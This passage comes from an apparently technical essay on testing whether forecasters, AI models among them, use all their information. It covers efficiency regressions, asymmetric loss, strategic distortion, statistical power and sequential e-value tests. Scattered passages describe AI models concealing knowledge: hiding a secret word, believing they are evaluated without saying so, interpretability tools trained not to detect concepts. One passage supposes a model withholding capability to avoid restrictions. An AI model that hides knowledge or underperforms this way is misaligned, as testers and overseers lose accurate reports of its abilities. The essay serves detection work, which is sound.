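A tester should run the regression on B both with and without the forecast, because hedging and noise can each make a predictor look as if it neglected B in one of the two. Including the forecast removes the false sign of neglect for a hedger, as it does for forecasts that are too extreme. A noisy predictor's errors are unrelated to B, but B gets some weight when the regression includes the forecast, because it helps to separate the real forecast from the noise. A clearly positive coefficient in both regressions is therefore better evidence that the predictor neglected B.

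Shading one topic is hard to notice. If the topic makes up a tenth of the questions, a 5-point shading raises the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.17025. The average error over all questions is half a point, and the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 0.997. The tester will find the distortion only by including the topic in the regression or using a search that can discover it.

Reversed answers are the easiest to detect. A predictor could not be wrong so reliably without information about the outcome, but this does not show that the errors are deliberate. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. One model's preferences were almost perfectly backwards when it had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of yes and no and the options came in a particular order. The researchers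 attribute this to a failure to connect the letters with their meanings.

### Establishing what the predictor had

A predictor that never saw the fundraising figures would make errors with the same slope on B, so the tester needs other evidence that the predictor had the figures. Testers of an AI system can put the figures in the prompt, ask about them in a separate question, test whether the model remembers them, or look for them in its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

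Putting a fact in the prompt gives the model access to it, but does not prove that the model understood its relevance. A model may read that a candidate raised two million dollars without knowing whether that is a lot for such an election. It may also overlook the figure. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) cites earlier research in which models had trouble retrieving relevant information from deep inside long prompts.

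A model can fail to work out an answer even when a short prompt contains all the information it needs. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two units up, and asked models whether the ant ended at a given position. The smallest model answered yes every time. The researchers then looked for the correct answer in that model's output probabilities and activations. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct position scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. For paths of four to six moves, the output probabilities reached only 0.54 and the activations 0.58.

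There is a gap between the mathematical definition of efficiency and what testers want to know. The conditional expectation uses everything that anyone could compute from the information with unlimited time and skill. A model that doesn't do this computation is inefficient by that standard, even if it could not have done better. Testers can narrow the gap by stating the information in a form that needs little interpretation, such as "the candidate has raised twice as much as any rival".

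A tester can check whether the model understands the fact by giving it the same prompt in a new session and asking whether the fundraising figures are favourable and which way they should move the forecast. A correct answer shows that the model can interpret the figures when asked about them, but not whether it thought of them while forecasting.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a model may have information that its answer doesn't express. In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues gave the smallest model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered yes to all of them. But its preference for yes over no tended to be stronger when the conclusion was valid, with an AUC of 0.89. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as yes increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. *Causal Tongue-Tie*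 (2026) reports a similar gap in questions about cause and effect that go against common sense. The models' activations contained the right direction, but their yes-or-no answers did not express it. Testers should therefore compare the model's answer probabilities across many questions, some where the right answer is yes and some where it is no.

A model may also hide what it knows when asked about it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to learn a secret word but never state it. To check that each model had learned its word, the researchers asked it for an obvious hint and had another model rate how well the hint fitted. A tester who suspects concealment can likewise ask for something that depends on the hidden fact instead of the fact itself.

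Recall tests are useful for facts that the model could have learned only in training. Bhaskara and colleagues asked four leading models about past events from a prediction market. A model that claimed to remember an event had to give details that the researchers could check. The researchers then took new forecasting questions and measured how well each model remembered the ten most similar past questions. Better recall went with better forecasts. Compared with partly correct recall, recalling the wrong outcome predicted about three times as much extra loss as recalling nothing. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that poor recall caused the errors, because a model may recall and forecast better on topics that its training data covered well.

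A model may have a fact, lack it, or have a false memory of it. Suppose a model has to recall B and gets it backwards a fifth of the time. If it gives the recalled value full weight, the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 0.8, as with random noise, and the errors have a slope of 0.08 on the true B, as if the model had partly neglected B. If it correctly adjusted for its unreliable recall, it would give the recalled value 60% of the usual weight and pass the test. To tell a false memory from neglect, the tester should ask the model about the particular fact and not just the general topic. Even then, a model that recalls a fact when asked may not have recalled it while forecasting.

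Reading activations could show what information was in the model while it made the forecast. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic thinks this is becoming more important because its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. One method is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a fact from the activations. In the experiment with 1,200 conclusions, a probe distinguished valid from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, although the model always said yes. But the output probabilities alone gave an AUC of 0.89, and for a larger model the difference was only 0.008, so testers who can see those probabilities may gain little from reading activations.

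Probes can also mislead. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.82, because invalid conclusions often sounded less plausible. In a forecasting test, a probe that finds the fundraising figure in the activations may show only that the model read the prompt. A more informative finding would be that the model's internal estimate of the candidate's chances rises with the figure while its reported forecast stays the same.

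Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used one on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The paper supported such findings with independent methods, since the tool's training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Finding nothing with such a tool is weaker evidence than finding something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and found that further training on the activations of a model with a secret can leave these tools unable to detect particular concepts. Such a tool could report that a forecaster knew nothing about B when the information was in its activations.

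## Can predictable errors reveal a motive?

An efficient forecaster's errors are unpredictable only if its loss function makes the mean the best report. An efficiency regression therefore tests two assumptions at once: that the forecaster used all its information, and that it was trying to minimize squared error or another loss with the same best report. If the regression finds predictable errors, either assumption may be false. A forecaster with a reason to lean in one direction will make predictable errors even if it uses all its information.

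### When one direction costs more

Suppose that predicting a candidate's share of the vote too high costs three times as much per point as predicting it too low. Raising the forecast f slightly costs three units if the outcome falls below f and saves one unit if it falls above. The best forecast is where the two balance:

3P(Y < f) = P(Y > f), so P(Y < f) = 1/4.

The forecaster should report the 25th percentile of the outcomes it expects. If the outcome is normally distributed, that percentile is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the outcome will exceed the forecast by 0.67 standard deviations on average.

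Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points in districts with many polls and 6 points in districts with few. The average error is about 1.3 points in the first group and 4.0 in the second. A tester who regresses the errors on a variable for "few polls" gets a slope of 2.7 points, with a t statistic of about 4.3 if there are 100 districts of each kind. The slope appears even though the forecaster knew how many polls there were and used that fact correctly, because any variable that predicts volatility will predict this forecaster's errors.

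Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out how badly this undermines the standard tests. Their main example is a lopsided version of squared error. If e is the forecast error, the loss is

αe² when e is positive, and (1 − α)e² when e is negative.

With α = 1/2 this is ordinary squared error, and with a smaller α it costs more to predict too high. A forecaster who minimizes this loss and uses all the available information satisfies

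E[eg] = (1 − 2α)E[|e|g]

for every g that one can compute from the information. The usual regression assumes that the right-hand side is zero. When it isn't, a variable that predicts the size of the errors will also seem to predict their direction.

Even a modest asymmetry can lead a test to wrongly reject efficiency. With α = 0.4, predicting too high is penalized one and a half times as heavily as predicting too low by the same amount, and if outcomes are normally distributed, the average error is about 0.16 standard deviations. A tester who uses 100 forecasts to check at the 5% level whether the average error is zero would wrongly reject efficiency more than a third of the time.

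A forecaster's misuse of information can also go undetected if its loss function pushes the errors in the opposite direction. In one calculation by Elliott and colleagues, a sufficiently asymmetric loss cancelled a bias of 3.5 standard errors, making it almost undetectable.

### Estimating the loss from the errors

If the tester knows the loss function, they can solve this by replacing the error in the regression with the derivative of the loss. For squared error, the test stays essentially the same. In the 25th percentile example, the derivative depends only on whether the outcome fell below the forecast, so the tester would check that this happens a quarter of the time both where there are many polls and where there are few.

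If α is unknown, Elliott and colleagues estimate it from the errors. In the simplest case, the estimate is the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high. If those forecasts missed by 40 points in total and the ones that were too low missed by 60, the estimate is 0.4. Each additional variable implies its own value of α, and they test whether a single value can fit them all.

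The forecaster in the earlier worked example, who said 60% on all 1,000 questions, fails this test. When there was a favourable poll, 30% of the questions resolved no, with an error of 0.6 each, and 70% resolved yes, with an error of 0.4 each. The too-high forecasts contribute 0.18 of an average absolute error of 0.46, so α would have to be 0.39. Without a poll, they contribute 0.30 of 0.50, so α would have to be 0.60. An α of 0.39 implies that predicting too high is penalised more heavily than predicting too low, and 0.60 implies the reverse. With 500 questions in each group, chance can't plausibly account for the difference, so a fixed asymmetry of this kind does not explain the forecaster's errors.

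Many human forecasters do have this excuse. Elliott and colleagues studied 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had each predicted the growth of nominal output in the United States for at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them predicted too low on average. The researchers ran their tests with seven sets of variables. When they assumed symmetric loss, between 19 and 56 forecasters failed at the 5% level, depending on the set. When they let α vary, the failure rate for most sets was close to the 5% expected by chance. For example, 7 forecasters failed with one set and 5 with another. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so a modest asymmetry was enough.

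They also used another survey to compare forecasters with different employers. The estimates for academics were closer to one half than those for economists in industry and banking, who may have more reason to fear one kind of error. This fits the theory, but there were only six academics. In the published version of the paper, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2008) report that forecasters seem to dislike bad surprises, such as lower growth or higher inflation than they predicted.

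Elliott and colleagues warn that their test probably has little power with so few forecasts per person, so these results do not show that the forecasters were efficient. An estimate of α also describes how someone's forecasts lean but does not establish why. A forecaster who always guesses low out of habit could get the same estimate as one whose employer punishes high guesses.

### What one must assume about preferences

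The forecaster's 60% prediction would be justifiable if the penalty for its errors depended on the poll. For instance, it might be penalized more for predicting too high when a candidate has favourable polls. If the tester allows the loss function to vary with every piece of information, almost any pattern of errors can be justified by some loss function.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studies this problem for people who make decisions based on predictions, such as judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A researcher sees whom a judge released and which of those people later failed to appear in court. But the researcher does not know how the judge weighs a missed court date against needless detention, or what the judge noticed in the courtroom. And no one observes whether the detained defendants would have appeared if released.

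In a 2022 working-paper version, Rambachan proves that identifying systematic mistakes in this setting requires two kinds of assumption. First, at least one characteristic of the defendants must affect the judge's beliefs about risk but not the judge's preferences. Otherwise, a judge with sufficiently varied preferences could have made the same decisions without any mistake. Second, there must be an informative limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, because otherwise the judge might have had perfect private information about everyone detained.

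Call the characteristics that may affect preferences x₀ and the ones that affect only beliefs x₁. A judge whose beliefs are accurate releases defendants whose risk seems to be below some threshold and detains those whose risk seems to be above it. The threshold may depend on x₀ but not on x₁. So for every value of x₀,

max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁).

Here μ₁ is the share of released defendants who failed to appear, and μ̄₀ is the highest possible share of detained defendants who would have failed to appear if released. The maximum is over all values of x₁ where the judge released anyone, and the minimum is over all values where the judge detained anyone.

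Suppose x₀ is race and x₁ is the defendant's record of missing court dates. Among defendants of the same race, 45% of those released with a long record fail to appear, while at most 30% of those detained with a clean record would have failed to appear if released. The judge could have done better by releasing more people with clean records and fewer with long ones. Private information can't explain these decisions, because a judge who used it well would have released people who were less risky than those detained.

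Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City from 2008 to 2013. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which let him put limits on the missing outcomes. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

In this framework, a "mistake" means that no combination of accurate beliefs, private information and preferences allowed by the researcher could produce the decisions. A judge who deliberately favoured defendants with long records would also fail the test if the researcher had assumed that records affect only beliefs. Rambachan suggests repeating the analysis with different assumptions about which characteristics affect preferences, to see how elaborate the preferences must be to justify the decisions.

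An AI forecaster is easier to study in one respect, because it states its predictions and the tester can usually observe every outcome. But to conclude that the forecaster misused a poll, the tester still has to assume that the poll changed the best forecast without changing what the forecaster stood to gain from an error.

### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

Economists have long suspected that some professional forecasters distort their forecasts on purpose. To test this, they first had to specify a motive, because different motives bias forecasts in different directions.

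*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two motives forecasters might have. Each forecaster combines public information with some private evidence. If the public information points to growth of 2%, the private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%.

The first motive is to seem well informed. An audience that trusts the forecaster can infer from a forecast of 3% that the forecaster's private evidence pointed to 4%, and will later compare that evidence with the outcome. But the forecaster expects an outcome of about 3%, so evidence pointing to 4% will probably look inaccurate. The forecaster would rather the audience infer evidence pointing to 3%, which would have led to a forecast of 2.5%. The forecaster therefore moves the forecast towards what everyone already believes.

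This trick stops working once the audience expects it. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that a forecaster then cannot reveal all their private evidence in equilibrium. In the simplest informative equilibrium, the forecaster says only whether the evidence was above or below what everyone expected.

The second motive is to win a contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster. Moving slightly away from the honest forecast hardly reduces the chance of being right, and it leaves fewer rivals to share the prize with. Forecasters therefore exaggerate their private evidence. With very many contestants, the forecast in this example is 3.2%.

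The table shows the results when the public information and the private evidence each have a standard error of one point. The last row adds a forecaster who reports honestly but overestimates the precision of the private evidence by 62%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Mincer-Zarnowitz slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.0% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shades the forecast for a trusting audience | 2.5% | 2 | 0.63 |
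| Reports only "high" or "low" | 2.6% | 1 | 0.68 |
| Competes in a contest | 3.2% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Honest but overconfident | 3.2% | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The forecaster who says only "high" or "low" has the largest errors in the table but still passes the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, as does the weather expert in the previous section.

The last two rows are identical because the contestant and the overconfident forecaster give the private evidence the same weight. No regression on their forecasts, outcomes or evidence could show that the contestant is knowingly exaggerating while the overconfident forecaster is making an honest mistake.

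### What the data showed

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested whether people who forecast the same thing repeatedly bias their forecasts to appear able. Clients may judge a forecaster by the pattern of the forecasts before they know the outcome, so a weak forecaster has a reason to imitate the patterns of able ones. This imitation would bias forecasts towards those typical of accurate forecasters. Instead, the biases resembled the habits of forecasters with large errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models and concluded that the evidence was consistent with psychological explanations.

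*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, describes the size of the bias in forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills. For every 10 basis points (0.10 percentage points) that a forecaster went above the previous month's consensus, the forecast tended to be too high by a further 5.6 to 7.9 basis points. On average, therefore, more than half of each departure from the consensus was a mistake.

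Laster and colleagues think this pattern can be strategic after all, if forecasters gain publicity by being right when others are wrong. In their model, all forecasters have the same information, and those who predict the outcome correctly share a prize. Suppose there are 100 forecasters, and growth has a 30% chance of being 2% and a 5% chance of being 4%. If everyone predicts 2%, each can expect 0.3% of the prize, but someone who switches to 4% can expect 5%. Forecasters will keep switching until 30 of them predict 2% and 5 predict 4%, when each can expect 1%. If forecasters care only about publicity, their forecasts end up spread out in proportion to the probabilities, even though they all agree on those probabilities.

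If the model is right, forecasters who benefit most from publicity will stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this on forecasts of US economic growth made from 1976 to 1995 and published in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from being noticed, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Forecasters at industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found a similar difference between independent forecasters and those at financial institutions in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel.

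These comparisons link distortion to an incentive, which a regression on one person's errors cannot do. They do not establish whether the incentive changed people's behaviour, because bold people may prefer to work for themselves.

*Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that as forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) gives details from an earlier version of the work, which used *Business Week*'s forecasts from 1971 to 1992. Forecasts of national output differed from the consensus by an extra 0.22 percentage points for every ten years of experience. The increase was concentrated among 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names during the period, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little.

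This is better evidence of a motive, because the incentive changed while the forecaster stayed the same. But the group had only 11 people, and founding a firm also changes other things, such as the clients and the available data. The general effect of experience has not replicated well. Mitchell and Pearce did not find it in the *Wall Street Journal* panel. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 1997) reported results that contradicted Lamont's, from a survey that does not publish forecasters' names. If forecasters behave differently when nobody can identify them, that would suggest a concern for reputation, but Stark's survey also used a different method from *Business Week*'s.

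Ottaviani and Sørensen note that most studies find exaggeration, which fits the contest theory but not the shading theory. Exaggeration fits overconfidence equally well, as the table shows. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas tried to separate the explanations by examining how forecasters respond to several kinds of public information. The leading strategic theories predict either that forecasters use public information correctly, given their private evidence, or that they overreact to all news. In surveys of inflation forecasts, forecasters overreacted to some kinds of public information and underreacted to others.

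Broer and Kohlhas can explain this mixture by assuming that forecasters overrate their own evidence and underrate other people's. They also found the same patterns among non-professional forecasters, who have less of a reputation to protect. This favours error as the main explanation, but only over the strategic theories they considered. Economists could rule out particular motives because each implied a definite prediction, but they could not rule out motives in general.

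### Setting the stakes for an AI system

The tester of an AI forecaster may know the loss function used to train it. If a developer trained the model to minimize the Brier score, it is natural to assume squared-error loss and use the ordinary regressions. But the model may have then gone through reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. It may then forecast as if it were minimizing some other loss, which one could call its effective objective.

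If the people rating a model's answers punish confident mistakes more than they reward confident successes, the model may learn to hedge, which gives a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope above 1. If they are more upset by a disaster the model dismissed than by a false alarm, it may learn to give disasters probabilities that are too high. In both cases, the training rewards make its errors predictable even if it used all its information. A model that is still learning how often such events happen can show a similar bias without any such reward.

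Elliott and colleagues' method can help because a simple asymmetry leaves a recognizable pattern in probability forecasts. If their lopsided squared error penalizes predicting too high three times as heavily as predicting too low, the best report has a third of the odds the forecaster believes. A forecaster who believes 90% reports 75%, one who believes 50% reports 25%, and one who believes 10% reports 3.6%. These reports are badly calibrated, but each corresponds to exactly one belief. With enough resolved questions, a tester can recover the beliefs by checking how often events happen at each reported level. If a poll still predicts the errors after this correction, the asymmetry can't be the whole explanation.

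An economist has to infer a forecaster's incentives from past events, but a tester of AI systems can set the incentives and vary them, for example by asking the same question in separate sessions with different penalties. If the tester penalizes overestimates three times as heavily as underestimates and then reverses the penalties, a model that understands them and acts on them should move its forecast of a vote share from the 25th percentile of its distribution to the 75th. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, did something similar with people, varying their incentives to misreport in a laboratory experiment. As theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

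This advantage has limits. A model told about a penalty may not try to avoid it, so an unchanged forecast may mean only that the instruction had no effect. A model might also withhold information for an unrelated reason, such as to avoid restrictions that would follow if it seemed too capable. Changing the penalties for high and low forecasts would not affect that motive, so the tester would have to change what the model expects to happen if it does well.

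## How many predictions does the test need?

A tester with too few questions can miss a real distortion, because the outcome of a single yes-or-no question is mostly chance. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when it exists. Testers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means they miss a real effect of that size one time in five and, when there is no effect, wrongly report one time in twenty.

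### The formula

Suppose a tester regresses the forecast error on a variable z. Let β be the true slope, σ² the variance of the part of the error that z does not explain, and N the number of independent questions. The standard error of the estimated slope is approximately

SE = √(σ² / (N × Var(z))).

The test rejects efficiency when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate is roughly normally distributed around β, and it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below β 80% of the time. For 80% power, β must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting β = 2.80 × SE and solving for N gives

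N = 7.84 × σ² / (β² × Var(z)),

where 7.84 is the square of 2.80.

For yes-or-no questions, σ² is mostly the chance variance p(1 − p), which no forecaster can remove. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the slope, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many questions. The variance of z depends on how the tester chooses the questions. If z equals 1 for questions on a suspect topic and 0 for the rest, its variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the questions are on that topic.

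Suppose the error variance is 0.20 and half the questions carry the flag. If the forecaster shades its forecasts by 10 points on the flagged topic, the tester needs about 630 questions to detect it. Detecting a 5-point shading takes about 2,500 questions, and a 2-point shading about 15,700. If only a tenth of the questions are on the topic, the variance of the flag falls to 0.09, and detecting a 5-point shading takes about 7,000 questions.

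Leaving out an important signal is much easier to detect. In the earlier example with a poll (A) and fundraising figures (B), the predictor that ignores B makes errors with a slope of 0.2 on B, which has a variance of 1. The remaining variance of the errors is 0.17, so a tester who has B needs only about 34 questions. If the tester has only a proxy whose correlation with B is 0.3, the slope on the proxy (scaled to a variance of 1) is 0.06, and the tester needs about 450 questions.

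### Testing many variables

A tester who checks 100 irrelevant variables at the 5% level can expect five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% among the tests, so each variable is tested at the 0.05% level. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.48, and (3.48 + 0.84)² ≈ 18.7 replaces 7.84 in the formula. Detecting a 5-point shading then takes about 6,000 questions instead of 2,500. The required number grows slowly after that, to about 7,700 questions for 1,000 variables.

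A less strict correction limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Dominus used one when comparing the accuracy of 527 entries on ForecastBench with that of market prices. Without the correction, two entries were significantly more accurate than the market. However, 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look better. After the correction, no entry was significantly more accurate. Dominus still reports the uncorrected results for the two entries because other people had singled them out before the analysis. A tester can likewise avoid the correction by naming the suspect variable in advance.

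The split-sample search described earlier avoids the correction too, but the questions used to train the model cannot count towards the 2,500.

### Related questions

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but forecasting questions often depend on the same events. One of the main requirements for a question set in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) is that outcomes be as uncorrelated as possible, partly to increase statistical power.

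Suppose the questions come in clusters of ten, such as ten questions about one election, and the errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2. If all ten questions share the same value of the flag, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

Detecting a 5-point shading then takes about 7,000 questions, or 700 clusters. Adding questions to each cluster helps less and less, and with this correlation a cluster never provides more information than five independent questions would.

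The penalty disappears if the flag varies within clusters. When half the questions in every cluster have the flag, anything that pushes the whole cluster's errors up or down cancels out of the comparison, and the required number of predictions falls to about 2,000. A tester can do this with a fact that appears in only some of the prompts, but not with a topic that all ten questions share.

In the worst case, one event affects every prediction in the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether a whole series of later tosses favours heads or tails, with the favoured side having a probability of 2/3. A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden result should say 50% every time. The correlation between errors is only 1/9, but because it applies to every pair, 1,000 tosses give about as much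 information about the average error as nine independent ones. The 2024 presidential election similarly affected many questions about American politics in 2025. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a different starting date.

Overlapping forecasts cause the same problem. If a forecaster predicts inflation a year ahead every month, one surprise can affect twelve forecasts. Diebold and Lopez describe a remedy that sorts the errors into twelve series without overlap, tests each at one twelfth of the 5% level, and rejects efficiency if any series fails. This keeps the false alarm rate below 5%, but it can greatly reduce power because each test has a twelfth of the data and a stricter threshold.

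### Replacing the outcome

Most of the noise in these tests comes from the outcome, so a tester can gain statistical power by replacing the outcome with a good forecast from another source, h, and regressing h − f on z. If the errors of h are unrelated to z, this regression has the same slope, on average, as the one that uses outcomes. It is less noisy when h and f differ by only a few points, because an outcome of 0 or 1 is usually much further from f. If h − f has a variance of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 points, detecting a 5-point shading takes about 125 questions instead of 2,500. The tester also doesn't have to wait for the questions to resolve.

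The reference forecast must not share the distortion. If both forecasts are 5 points too low on the topic, the tester can't detect the distortion by comparing them. If only the reference is too low, the tester will blame the wrong forecaster. A reference with half the distortion halves the slope, so the tester needs about 500 questions. Two AI forecasters that learned from similar data may well share a distortion. The tester can check the reference against outcomes, but this requires the larger sample, so it makes sense mainly when the tester will use the same reference in many later tests.

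Simulated worlds may avoid this problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models about future events in such worlds, with 4,655 yes-or-no questions across 30 models in its main run. If a tester could rerun a world 25 times from the moment of the forecast, the share of runs in which the event happened would be an unbiased estimate of its probability. The variance of that estimate would be about 0.20/25 = 0.008, low enough to detect a 5-point shading with roughly 100 questions if the forecasts were otherwise accurate.

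Economists studied the power of efficiency tests by simulating 100 quarters of inflation data, with forecasts at several horizons, and running the tests at the 10% significance level. When the forecasts contained random noise with nearly three times the variance of the efficient forecast, the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression detected it at least 93% of the time.

Noise that affected only the longer-range forecasts was harder to detect. One test regressed the outcome on the earliest forecast and all later revisions. If the forecasts were efficient, each slope should be 1. With four horizons, the test rejected efficiency in only 9% to 11% of the simulations, about as often as it would by chance. The rate rose to 66% when the test used the latest forecast, which had no added noise, in place of the outcome.

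The same simulations show that the approximate formula can fail when a test estimates many coefficients from little data. A joint Mincer-Zarnowitz test of eight horizons rejected perfectly efficient forecasts more than 80% of the time, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 10%.

### Checking the results as they arrive

An ordinary test produces more false positives if the tester checks the results repeatedly, which is tempting when questions resolve over months. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly flag an efficient forecaster about 14% of the time. With ten checks the rate is about 19%, and it keeps rising as checks are added.

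*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) uses a method that allows any number of looks at the data. It relies on e-values, which are nonnegative quantities that average at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. One can think of an e-value as the payoff from betting one unit of money against the hypothesis.

In the example with A and B, the tester could multiply the money after each question by 1 + B(Y − f). Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and fundraising is favourable, so B = 1. The money grows by a factor of 1.3 if the candidate wins and shrinks to 0.3 of its value if the candidate loses. If 0.7 is the right probability, the average factor is

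0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1,

so the bet makes no money on average. If the predictor has ignored B, the true probability is 0.9 and the average factor is 1.2.

By Ville's inequality, if the forecasts are efficient, the probability that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check after every question and reject efficiency at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20 units. To allow for a slope in either direction, the tester can bet half a unit on each. If the predictor ignores B, the winning half typically grows by about 11% per question and reaches 20 units after about 36 questions. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the tester needs to allow for roughly 55 questions, compared with 34 for a single test at the end. The loss of power can be smaller in other settings. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) found e-values competitive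 with established tests.

Overlapping forecasts increase the number of predictions needed here too. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, one version of the method keeps twelve separate running products and averages the highest value each has reached. Grob and colleagues' formula implies that this average must reach about 135 instead of 20.

Sequential tests can also show when a forecaster went wrong. Grob and colleagues tested the calibration of inflation models and found failures concentrated in particular periods, such as the global financial crisis in the United States and the surge in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. A test on the full sample can miss these failures, especially if forecasts that are too low in one period offset forecasts that are too high in another. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe, 2021) provides confidence intervals for comparing two forecasters'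 scores that remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

### What current benchmarks can detect

ForecastBench issues 500 questions per round, and Dominus counted up to 3,076 resolved market questions for a single AI entry. *AIA Forecaster* introduced a benchmark of 1,610 questions from a prediction market. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 113 questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 99 questions, 63 of them yes-or-no, to both AI systems and professional forecasters.

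The table shows the smallest shading that the test could detect with 80% power for each set, if the error variance is 0.20 and the flag covers half the questions. The last column assumes clusters of ten with a shared flag and a correlation of 0.2.

| Question set | Questions | Independent questions | Clustered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, most resolved market questions for one AI entry | 3,076 | 5 points | 8 points |
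| *AIA Forecaster*'s market benchmark | 1,610 | 6 points | 10 points |
| One ForecastBench round, once all questions resolve | 500 | 11 points | 19 points |
| Metaculus questions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* | 113 | 24 points | 39 points |
| Yes-or-no questions shared with professionals, spring 2026 | 63 | 32 points | 53 points |

The first row may be too pessimistic, because many of ForecastBench's market questions are nearly settled. About half have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and the price on the day forecasts are due has a Brier score of only 0.077. With an error variance of 0.08, the same 3,076 independent questions could be enough to detect a 3-point shading. But a forecaster can't lower a 2% forecast by 3 points, so the average distortion would probably be smaller too.

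Pooling many models helps less than it seems to, because all forecasts on a question are scored against the same outcome. Dominus analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts, but they came from 572 entries answering a few thousand questions.

Testers can't easily collect more past questions either. Manifold, a prediction platform that uses play money, resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in the second half of 2024, but Paleka and colleagues note that many were personal, such as whether the person asking would lift weights that day. The questions must also resolve after the model's training data ends, and developers have been releasing models sooner after that point, which shortens the window. To find a shading of 2 or 3 points, a tester will usually need a reference forecast.

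### Reporting a clean result

A tester who finds no significant slope should report the smallest distortion that the test had a good chance of finding. For 80% power, that is 2.8 times the standard error. Suppose 500 independent questions give a slope of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.04. The tester should report that the test had 80% power only for distortions of 11 points or more, and that the 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to 11 points, because readers would learn very little from "no evidence of shading" alone.

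Comparisons of AI and human forecasters also suffer from small samples. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus's team of AI systems scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. Metaculus warns against reading this as a tie. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.8, so the comparison had 80% power only for gaps of about 5 points or more. In the next tournament, the gap was 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, concludes only that the sample is too small to confirm that the professionals were ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* goes further and treats p-values between 0.14 and 0.41 as a sign of likely parity, although it warns that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

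A tester should claim that a distortion is small only if the whole confidence interval lies inside a limit chosen in advance. A test at the 5% level usually uses a 90% interval. If the error variance is 0.20 and half the questions carry the flag, the tester needs about 2,700 independent questions to show that a forecaster shades by less than 5 points, even if the forecaster does not shade at all.

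## When does the test accuse an honest, competent predictor?

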